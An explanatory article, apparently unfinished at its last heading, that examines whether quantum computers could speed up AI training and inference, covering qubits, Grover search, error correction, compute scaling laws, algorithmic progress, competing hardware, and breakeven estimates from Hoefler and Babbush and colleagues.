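# Quantum computing as a source of processing power for AI, and how far it depends on research funding

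## What is a quantum computer, and what does "more processing power" mean for AI?

A quantum computer stores information in objects that obey quantum mechanics, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and calculates by controlling how they behave. For certain problems, theorists know methods that would let it reach the answer in far fewer steps than an ordinary, or "classical", computer. AI developers have improved their systems largely by using more and more classical computation. This is why people hope that quantum computers will provide the next increase in processing power, and that governments and companies can speed this up by funding research. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that quantum computing ventures already attract billions of dollars, and warns that without solid theory, much of that money could go to the wrong things.

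### Qubits, amplitudes and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has a number called an amplitude for each of those possibilities. Squaring the size of an amplitude gives the chance of seeing that outcome, so a qubit with amplitude 0.6 for 0 and −0.8 for 1 has a 36% chance of reading as 0 and a 64% chance of reading as 1. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition. Measuring a qubit means reading it, which returns a 0 or 1 and destroys the amplitudes. A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes of one or a few qubits without reading them, and a sequence of gates is a circuit, the quantum counterpart of a program.

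Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative. One common gate turns a definite 0 into an equal superposition, much like tossing a fair coin. Tossing the coin again leaves it just as random, but applying the gate again returns the qubit to 0 with certainty. The two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +½ and −½, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +½ each, which add up to 1. This cancelling and adding is called interference, and every quantum speedup depends on it.

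With several qubits, each combination of 0s and 1s has an amplitude, so *n* qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes, and thirty qubits have more than a billion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has spent years arguing against the popular belief, inspired by this growth, that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once and reads off the best one. His letter to the editor about a D-Wave machine, in *Speaking truth to parallelism*, calls the idea "fundamentally mistaken". As he explains in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, anyone who measures an equal superposition of all possible answers gets one of them at random, and could have picked a random answer without the machine. A useful algorithm has to arrange the gates so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to the right answer reinforce each other, without knowing the right answer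 in advance. Researchers have found ways to do this for some problems and not for others.

### Grover search, and two sizes of speedup

Grover (1996) worked out probably the clearest case in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*. Suppose a million items are in random order and exactly one meets some condition. A classical computer can only check them one by one, and it finds the item after about 500,000 look-ups on average.

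Grover's method begins with an equal superposition of all the items. Each has an amplitude of 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, and so a one-in-a-million chance of turning up. The machine then repeats a round of two operations:

1. A query (one use of the subroutine that checks the condition) flips the sign of the right item's amplitude, from 0.001 to −0.001. Measuring now would gain nothing, since the square has not changed.
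2. A fixed set of gates reflects every amplitude about the average of them all. The average is still almost exactly 0.001, so the wrong items hardly move. The right item sat 0.002 below the average and lands 0.002 above it, at 0.003.

One round has raised the chance of success from one in a million to nine in a million. The next raises the amplitude to about 0.005, and it keeps growing over further rounds. Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996) calculated in *Tight bounds on quantum searching* that the amplitude peaks after about (π/4)√N rounds for N items. For a million items, that means about 785 queries, after which the chance of failure is no more than one in a million. Half as many rounds give a 50% chance of success, while twice as many give almost none because the amplitude falls again. The computer is therefore not trying every answer and keeping the best, since running such a search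 for longer would not lose the answer.

When the query reads a stored table, Boyer and colleagues count two look-ups for each of the 785 rounds, because the machine must also erase the traces that the reading leaves behind. That makes about 1,570 look-ups, still a small fraction of 500,000. Other quantum methods can't do much better, because any quantum search of an unsorted list needs on the order of √N steps, according to a proof Grover cites.

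A quantum method offers a quadratic speedup if it needs about the square root of the number of steps a classical method needs. Much larger gains are possible when a problem has a mathematical structure that a quantum computer can exploit through interference. The best-known example is Peter Shor's 1994 method for splitting a large number into its prime factors. The time it takes grows only as a modest power of the number of digits, while the time taken by every known classical method grows much faster. In an exponential speedup, the number of classical steps grows exponentially faster than the number of quantum steps as the problem gets larger. The table compares Grover search with a hypothetical method that needs only *n*² steps for a problem of *n* bits.

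| Problem size (*n* bits) | Classical search, average look-ups | Grover search, rounds | Imaginary method with *n*² steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 520,000 | 804 | 400 |
| 40 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 820,000 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 840 million | 3,600 |
| 80 | 6.0 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10¹¹ | 6,400 |

These are counts of steps, not seconds. If each quantum step took a million times as long as a classical one, Grover search would be much slower than classical search at 20 bits, slightly slower at 40 and faster at 60. The breakeven time is the running time beyond which the quantum method is faster. It can be very long for a quadratic speedup, but is usually much shorter for an exponential one.

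The two examples also rest on different kinds of evidence. Mathematicians have proved that no classical method can search with as few queries as Grover's. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method for factoring doesn't exist, but decades of attempts have failed to find one, despite the money at stake in breaking codes. The term "quantum advantage" covers both, so it matters whether a claim compares the quantum machine with every possible classical method or only with the best known one. Some claims of the second kind have failed, including one described by Huang and colleagues, in which a quantum method for recommendation systems appeared exponentially faster until researchers found a classical method with comparable performance.

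### Physical and logical qubits

Real qubits don't behave as perfectly as this description assumes. A stray electric field or a little heat can act as an accidental measurement and collapse a qubit's amplitudes to a 0 or 1, which is called decoherence. A physical qubit (one hardware unit) typically keeps its quantum state for between microseconds and seconds, depending on the technology, according to *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (2025), an analysis of the workload at the American supercomputing centre NERSC.

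A classical computer can protect a bit by storing several copies and comparing them. *Developments in superconducting erasure qubits for hardware-efficient quantum error correction* (2026) explains that this method would ruin a quantum calculation, because reading the qubits collapses their quantum states. Quantum error correction instead spreads the information of one qubit over many physical qubits and measures only joint properties of the group, such as whether two neighbours agree. These measurements show where an error has occurred without revealing the information. The protected qubit is called a logical qubit, and a machine that corrects its errors fast enough to run long calculations is called a fault-tolerant quantum computer.

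The tutorial *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) estimates that hundreds or thousands of error-corrected, or logical, qubits would require hundreds of thousands or millions of physical ones, which is beyond the reach of current devices. The physicist John Preskill sees little reason to expect useful work from machines without error correction. These machines can already run circuits that the largest supercomputers cannot simulate by brute force. But Preskill (2025) notes in *Beyond NISQ* that no proposed commercial use of them has beaten the best classical methods on the best classical hardware, and that no persuasive theoretical argument suggests one will. Preskill's next milestone is a machine that can carry out about a million operations, for example on 100 logical qubits, which he roughly guesses would take tens of thousands of good physical qubits.

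### What AI's calculations consist of

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies these lists by tables of parameters. This operation, called matrix multiplication, accounts for the vast majority of the arithmetic. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, during training and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic.

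The sheer regularity of the work makes its cost easy to estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reasoned as follows. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2 operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

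training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Compute here means the total number of operations in the whole training run, not a speed, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model with 10¹¹ parameters (a hundred billion) and 10¹³ training tokens (ten trillion), the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 190 years, so developers divide the work among thousands of accelerators. These are conventional chips, such as GPUs, that do many multiplications at once.

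Using the finished model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Once users have put 3 × 10¹³ tokens through the model, their use has taken as many operations as its training did.

The rule is an approximation, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, a guide written at Google DeepMind, explains its limits. The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in the text, which dominates only for long texts, beyond roughly 64,000 tokens in a large model. Some designs, known as mixtures of experts, also send each token through only a fraction of the parameters, so the calculation should include only those parameters.

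Counting operations also leaves out the time chips spend moving numbers in and out of memory. In the layer that Ivanov and colleagues measured, matrix multiplication did nearly all the arithmetic but took only 61% of the running time. Even if the multiplication had taken no time, the layer would have run only about 2.6 times faster. Memory matters even more when a model generates text, because the model produces tokens one at a time and the chip does little arithmetic for each number it fetches. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) finds that the multiplications in training are mostly limited by arithmetic, and those in text generation mostly by memory.

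### Three meanings of "more processing power"

In the simplest sense, more processing power means faster arithmetic, so that the same network can be trained on the same data in less time or for less money. New generations of accelerators deliver this. A quantum computer could hardly do it by replacing the operations one for one, because Preskill's million-operation machine would fall short of the example above by a factor of 6 × 10¹⁸. Any gain would have to come from an algorithm that makes most of the operations unnecessary. Grover search does that for look-ups, but its task has a short description and a single short answer, whereas training takes in trillions of tokens and has to produce billions of parameters.

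More processing power can also mean needing less memory for the same task. Holevo's bound limits what anyone can reliably read out of *n* qubits to about *n* classical bits. So although 37 qubits have about 137 billion amplitudes, more than the model in the example has parameters, they would yield only about 37 bits. Qubits can still bring a saving for some questions. Huang and colleagues describe a sender who encodes a list of 2ⁿ numbers in *n* qubits. If the receiver wants to estimate how closely the list matches another list, the encoding brings no advantage. But if the receiver wants to know which of two complementary families the list belongs to, about *n* qubits can replace a classical message of about 2ⁿ bits, and the proof relies on no unproven conjecture.

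The last meaning is access to answers that ordinary computers cannot find in a practical amount of time. A classical computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate any quantum computer, but for some problems this would take longer than the age of the universe. These problems probably include factoring very large numbers and simulating some molecules and materials, whose own behaviour is quantum mechanical. An AI system might benefit by learning from the results or by calling on a quantum computer as a tool, but its own network would still run on the same chips at the same speed.

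### What goes by the name of "quantum AI"

Sellers apply the label "quantum AI" to very different products. The business research firm Gartner (2026) reserves it for AI that has to run on quantum hardware to achieve its claimed advantage in performance, cost or capability, and distinguishes it from three things that buyers often confuse with it. Classical AI, which includes every widely used chatbot, runs entirely on conventional chips. Quantum-inspired AI also runs on conventional chips but uses mathematics from quantum physics, such as tensor networks (a compact way of writing very large tables of numbers). Hybrid methods run small quantum circuits on a quantum processor and everything else on a classical computer, and are still limited to research and pilot projects.

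According to Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate, vendors who say "quantum AI" usually mean hybrid or quantum-inspired techniques, and no peer-reviewed result shows a quantum advantage on an AI workload in production. Gartner also predicts that no large-scale corporate AI workload will run on quantum hardware by 2028, but that forecast carries less weight than the observation about results so far. Regardless of the forecast, it is useful to distinguish quantum-inspired techniques from quantum computing. If a quantum-inspired program, such as one using tensor networks, cuts a company's computing bill, the saving comes from better software on a GPU and is no evidence that a quantum computer would cut the bill further.

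## How much does AI progress depend on computing hardware?

The argument that a hardware breakthrough would transform AI starts from the claim that more compute gives better models. Cheaper compute lets developers use more of it, so a sudden jump in hardware would bring new abilities forward, and whoever owned the hardware would have them first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added that faster computers also favour brute-force methods and leave people less time to prepare. A lot of evidence supports the first claim, but the later ones are less certain because hardware is only one of several things that have been improving at once.

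### Scaling laws, and what ten times more compute buys

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score the result. For example, they give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the next word in the text, "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token in a test text, and average the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

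Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper supplied the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, also trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

The curve assumes that the developer divides extra compute sensibly between more parameters and more data. A model with a loss of 2.00 typically gives the correct token a probability of 13.5%. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which lowers it to 1.78 and raises the typical probability to 16.8%. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss to 1.59 and raises the probability to 20.4%. Halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. The curve is fitted to experiments, and it has to flatten somewhere because nothing can predict human writing perfectly.

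No formula converts a lower loss into the ability to write software or prove theorems, and models with similar losses can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The comparison shows that what a developer uses compute for can matter as much as the amount. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of it.

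### Where the extra compute came from

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 80 times as much as the hundred-billion-parameter example in the previous section. Training compute for AI models in general has grown an average of 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

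The breakdown of growth in training compute is less certain than the total. Epoch AI calculates that using more chips accounts for about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models at any given time, and about 48% among the top five. Keeping the chips busier adds little. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third since 2018, which leaves perhaps a quarter for faster chips. That quarter is only a rough figure because the estimates cover different periods and samples, but it suggests that developers got most of their extra compute by buying more machines and running them for longer.

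In the third quarter of 2026, growth in the computing power of shipped TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs and Broadcom supplies, also came more from additional chips than from better ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, 65% more than in the previous one. Their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022). The larger number of chips accounted for a factor of 1.65, and the shift to more powerful ones for about 1.2.

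Some of these sources of growth are running out. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and on that trend they will reach nine months around 2027. Longer runs would make little economic sense, since a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. The total computing power of AI chips sold grows by only 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers lengthen their runs or give the biggest ones a larger share of the chips, and they can't do either indefinitely.

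Cheaper hardware would bring more compute, and the gain can be measured against the trend. Suppose a new chip did ten times as much arithmetic for the same money and electricity, and developers could switch to it overnight. At fivefold growth a year, they would immediately have the compute they would otherwise have reached in about 17 months, which is a large but one-time gain from a single invention.

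### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of how quickly this happens. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold each year, and another research team put the gain at around threefold. If threefold is right, and it multiplies with fivefold growth in compute, effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold chip is equivalent to about ten months of growth.

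The sources of these gains are less clear. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these make a reduction of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimates.

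The small scale may explain the shortfall. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, fifty million times less than Grok 4, and many improvements are worthwhile only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four in a run of 10²⁵. Patel and Han think the main achievement of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. On this view, hardware and algorithms are hard to treat as competing sources of progress, because much of what people call algorithmic progress consists of learning to use more hardware, and researchers could not have discovered it without that hardware.

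AI research also needs compute, because somebody has to test each idea. How much this compute contributes to faster research has been disputed since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed 80% of the acceleration in the company's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Faster researchers, human or artificial, have more experiments to run, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more compute at the same time.

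Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour without adding compute makes research about 2.1 times faster, while quadrupling both makes it four times faster. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on that exact equation. It does depend on how much Anthropic expanded its research compute, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

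### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, for its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the accompanying essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress at this kind of prediction underlies most advances in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

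Whether more compute alone could have produced a sevenfold faster fall depends on how quickly compute was growing before. Under a scaling law of the kind Kaplan and colleagues found, the yearly growth factor of compute would have to rise to the seventh power of its old value. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to start growing 78,000-fold a year, which is absurd. If it had been growing only 1.3-fold a year, an increase to about sixfold would have been enough.

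The second case may be closer to what happened. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the delayed scaling together with two years of accumulated research. This fits the data at least in part. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in loss came from bigger runs and how much from better methods or data.

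The size of the break is also in doubt. The test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times faster, depending on how it fits the trend. Techkoll also reports that two broad capability indices show no matching break, and that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

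Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time, but developers had also found uses for their chips in reinforcement learning and in letting models work longer on each question.

Whatever the exact mix, the break in February 2026 came from what OpenAI did with conventional hardware, since no chip became seven times faster that month. AI can therefore advance abruptly without a new kind of computer. Unused hardware also matters because, if gw is right, the chips for a big step were available well before OpenAI knew how to take it.

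### Sudden gains, safety work and rules that count FLOP

Safety researchers learn about each generation of models by testing it, and a big hardware jump could skip several generations. A hundredfold gain in affordable compute would equal almost three years of growth at the recent rate. Such a jump could also undermine rules that use compute as a proxy for danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2025 California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A quantum gate is neither an integer nor a floating-point operation, so if a quantum algorithm replaced most of the arithmetic in a training run, the official count would fall while the model stayed just as capable.

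Better algorithms already reduce the compute needed to train a model. At a threefold gain each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and a rule based on FLOP would not account for the change. Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure on which developers could base safety standards. Tenobrus, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss much better for this than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Replying to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), supports shared measures but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica describes.

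A quantum breakthrough would worsen a problem that regulators already have. It would be easier to handle than a new algorithm in one respect, because building, housing and powering a machine takes time and is fairly visible, whereas a new training method can spread as soon as someone describes it. The drawback of physical machines is that few people own them. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

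Even so, more hardware doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in early 2025, presumably for a fraction of the development cost. A quantum computer would give its owner the greatest advantage if it could do something that no improvement in software could reproduce on ordinary chips.

### Other ways to get faster hardware

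The table gives makers' figures for five approaches that compete with quantum computing. The figures describe peak or best-case performance, so they are better for judging rough size than for choosing the best approach.

| Route | Example | Speed or efficiency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerators | Nvidia A100 (2020), H100 (2022), B200 (2024) | 312, 989 and 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second | In production |
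| Lower precision | B200 with 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers | 2,250, 4,500 and 9,000 trillion operations per second | In production |
| Optical | Lightmatter processor (2025) | 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using about 80 watts | Prototype |
| Analog in-memory | IBM speech-recognition chip (2023) | Up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt | Research chip |
| Brain-inspired | Intel Hala Point (2024) | More than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt | Research system |

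The A100, H100 and B200 are successive generations of the chips that most AI developers use. Speed rose sevenfold from the first to the last, but power draw also rose, from 400 to 1,000 watts, so speed per watt rose only about threefold. The rate at which the chips can fetch data from memory rose about fourfold. Lower precision means writing each number with fewer bits, which lets the same chip handle more numbers at once. It has been an easy source of speed, but it is nearly used up because going from 4 bits to a single bit takes only two more halvings.

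Optical processors multiply numbers by changing the brightness of light as it passes through a circuit. The multiplication takes very little energy, but the machine has to convert signals between light and electricity at both ends, which also uses energy. Lightmatter's prototype ran real neural networks, but it was about as fast per watt as an A100, a chip five years older.

Analog in-memory chips are designed to reduce the energy used to move data. They store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, so passing a current through the cell performs the multiplication where the parameter is stored. IBM's reported performance per watt for its analog chips is about four times that of an H100 using 8-bit numbers. Analog chips are less accurate, however, because the conductances are imprecise and drift over time. Brain-inspired chips save energy by leaving each artificial neuron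 idle until a signal reaches it. Today's language models benefit less from this because most of their units are active most of the time.

Only the first two routes supply a significant share of AI's compute. The other three set a discouraging precedent for quantum computing. They run neural networks directly and don't need quantum error correction, yet they haven't displaced the GPU, even though working chips have existed for years.

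### What a quantum machine would have to beat

A quantum computer that becomes useful in ten years will compete with the chips and algorithms of that time. If accelerators keep improving 1.5-fold a year, roughly the pace from the A100 to the B200, and algorithms improve threefold a year, the combined gain would be 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold advantage over today's best methods would be gone in about three years. A quantum method could keep up only if it could use the same algorithmic improvements or if its advantage grew with problem size.

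A quantum computer would also have to speed up more than multiplication, because moving data takes much of the time, especially when trained models generate text. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so something other than the number of operations contributed a factor of about 1.8.

Shortages of electricity and memory might make it somewhat easier for quantum computers to compete with conventional chips. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 100,000 chips about five months, and the chips alone would use about 250 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A run ten times larger in the same time would need a million such chips and 700 megawatts, before counting cooling. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used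 about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. The high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need is also scarce. Three companies make nearly all of it, and one of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

When power and memory are the limits, a machine that did the same work with less of either would be useful even if it were no faster. For a quantum computer, that comparison would have to include its refrigeration or lasers, its control electronics, and the ordinary processors that work out which errors to correct. Many quantum computers would also be needed to add much to the supply of computing power. Building one that did the work of 10,000 H100s would be a major achievement, but its output would be equal to only 0.5% of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in TPUs in one quarter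 of 2026.

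## Could a quantum computer do AI's arithmetic faster?

A quantum computer that took over an accelerator's multiplications one for one would be billions of times slower. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compared a single chip like the one in Nvidia's A100 with a quantum computer that might exist some decades from now. They assumed 10,000 logical qubits and 10 microseconds per logical gate. They also assumed that the machine could operate on all its qubits at once and connect any two directly, though they knew of no error-correction scheme that could do both without slowing down by at least the square root of the number of qubits, here a factor of 100.

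| | A100-class chip | Special-purpose chip of the same size | Imagined quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 10,000 Gbit/s | 10,000 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
| 16-bit multiply-adds per second | 195 trillion | 550 trillion | 10,500 |
| 32-bit multiply-adds per second | 9.75 trillion | 215 trillion | 830 |
| Binary logic operations per second | 4,992 trillion | 77,000 trillion | 2.35 million |

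The published table has 235,000 in the last cell, but the method Hoefler and colleagues describe gives ten times as many, and they use the larger number in their later results. The A100 figure of 195 trillion is half the sum of the 312 trillion operations a second from the chip's matrix units and the 78 trillion from its other units, because a multiply-add counts as two operations. The middle column is for a hypothetical chip with half its area used for one kind of arithmetic unit.

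### Where the 10,500 comes from

To run ordinary logic, a quantum computer needs the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. This gate is expensive under error correction. A region of the machine called a factory first has to prepare a special quantum state, and each gate uses one up. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A 16-bit floating-point number has a 10-bit mantissa, which holds its significant digits. Hoefler and colleagues charge the quantum computer only for multiplying the mantissas. This takes 10 additions of 20 Toffoli gates each, one after another. At 10 microseconds per gate, the 200 gates take 2 milliseconds, so one multiplier completes 500 multiplications a second.
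2. A multiplier needs 50 logical qubits for its numbers and 5.5 factories to keep it supplied. Each factory takes up as much room as 77 logical qubits, which brings the total to about 474.
3. A machine with 10,000 logical qubits has room for 21 such multipliers, and 21 × 500 = 10,500.

The factories therefore take up almost 90% of each multiplier's space. The estimate is still optimistic, because it leaves out additions and the extra work of making every step reversible, as quantum computation requires.

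Training the hundred-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 × 10²⁴ multiply-adds. At peak speed, the single A100-class chip would need about 490 years and the imagined quantum computer about 9 trillion, so matching the chip would take nearly 19 billion such quantum computers. Multiplying many pairs of numbers in superposition doesn't help, because a measurement would return only one of the products, and the next layer of the network needs them all.

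### Input and output

The figure of 1 Gbit/s assumes that the machine uses one gate for each bit it reads or writes. If 10,000 qubits each complete a gate every 10 microseconds, the machine can read or write a billion bits a second. According to Hoefler and colleagues, QRAM, a proposed quantum memory, would face the same limit because a scalable version would need its own error-corrected gates.

The quantum computer would take about two days to read ten trillion tokens of training text once, at roughly 17 bits per token. The parameters are a bigger problem, since the machine has far too few qubits to hold them and would have to fetch them repeatedly. A hundred billion parameters at 16 bits each come to 1.6 trillion bits, which the conventional chip can read in 0.16 seconds and the quantum computer in 27 minutes. A model generating text for a single user needs all of its parameters for every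 token, so the quantum computer would spend 27 minutes per token on reading alone.

Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers suit problems with a lot of computation and little data. Factoring is an ideal case, since a few thousand bits go in and a few thousand come out. Training a language model involves a lot of computation but also a lot of data.

### When fewer steps make up for slower ones

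A quantum computer could still win if its algorithm needed far fewer steps. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, a paper from Google's quantum computing group, derived a simple formula for when this happens. Suppose that both computers solve a problem by calling some subroutine over and over, for instance one that checks a candidate answer. The quantum computer makes *M* calls and the classical one makes *M*ᵈ, so *d* = 2 is a quadratic speedup, *d* = 3 a cubic one and *d* = 4 a quartic one. The running times are:

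quantum time = *M* × t_Q

classical time = *M*ᵈ × t_C / S

Here t_Q and t_C are the times that one call takes on each computer, and S is the factor by which the classical side gains from using many processors at once. The two times are equal when *M*ᵈ⁻¹ = t_Q S / t_C. Putting that value of *M* into the quantum time gives the breakeven time:

T* = t_Q × (t_Q S / t_C)^(1/(d−1))

On any problem that takes the quantum computer less time than T*, the classical computer is faster.

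Babbush and colleagues assume superconducting qubits, a round of error checking every microsecond, and 165 rounds per Toffoli gate, so each gate takes about 170 microseconds. In their most generous example, a call needs only 100 Toffoli gates, so t_Q is 17 milliseconds. They assume an ordinary 3 GHz processor core does the work of each gate in one clock cycle, so t_C is 33 nanoseconds. With a quadratic speedup and a single core, T* is (17 ms)² / 33 ns, or 2.4 hours. With 3,000 cores sharing the work perfectly, T* rises to 304 days, which they round to a year. Using 3,000 cores is a reasonable comparison, since the quantum computer would probably need thousands just to work out which of its errors to correct.

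The second example applies a real algorithm, simulated annealing, to a standard test problem. The algorithm must set 512 switches to +1 or −1 to minimise a total that depends on every pair of them. It proposes random changes and accepts every improvement, but accepts harmful changes less often as it proceeds. A quantum version needs about 2,600 Toffoli gates per step, so each step takes 440 milliseconds (t_Q), whereas optimised classical code takes 7 nanoseconds. Even against one classical core, the quantum computer would take 320 days to break even. By then the classical computer would have taken 4 × 10¹⁵ steps, and most problems of this size need far fewer.

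The next table uses the same two step times but supposes that the speedup could be larger.

| Speedup | Breakeven against 1 core | Classical side 1,000 times faster | Classical side a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The difference comes from the exponent 1/(d−1). One quantum step takes as long as 63 million classical ones, so with a quadratic speedup the quantum computer needs 63 million steps to catch up. With a cubic speedup it needs only the square root of that number, about 7,900, and with a quartic speedup the cube root, about 400. Adding classical processors also delays the catch-up point less when the speedup is larger. However, nobody expects a quartic speedup for simulated annealing, and Babbush and colleagues could name only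 a few quartic speedups for any problem. One is Matthew Hastings's method for tensor principal component analysis, which looks for a hidden signal in a large noisy table of numbers.

Hoefler and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different method. They allow the quantum computer a million seconds, just under 12 days, and calculate how many operations each call could contain for the quantum computer to beat one special-purpose chip in that time.

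| Operation | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiply-add | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
| 32-bit multiply-add | 0.003 | 1,630 | 130,000 |
| Binary logic | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

With a quadratic speedup, even one 16-bit multiplication per call would be too much, since the quantum computer would take 58 days to break even. A call that ran one token through the hundred-billion-parameter model would contain 10¹¹ multiply-adds, far more than even a quartic speedup would allow.

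### Newer chips and newer error correction

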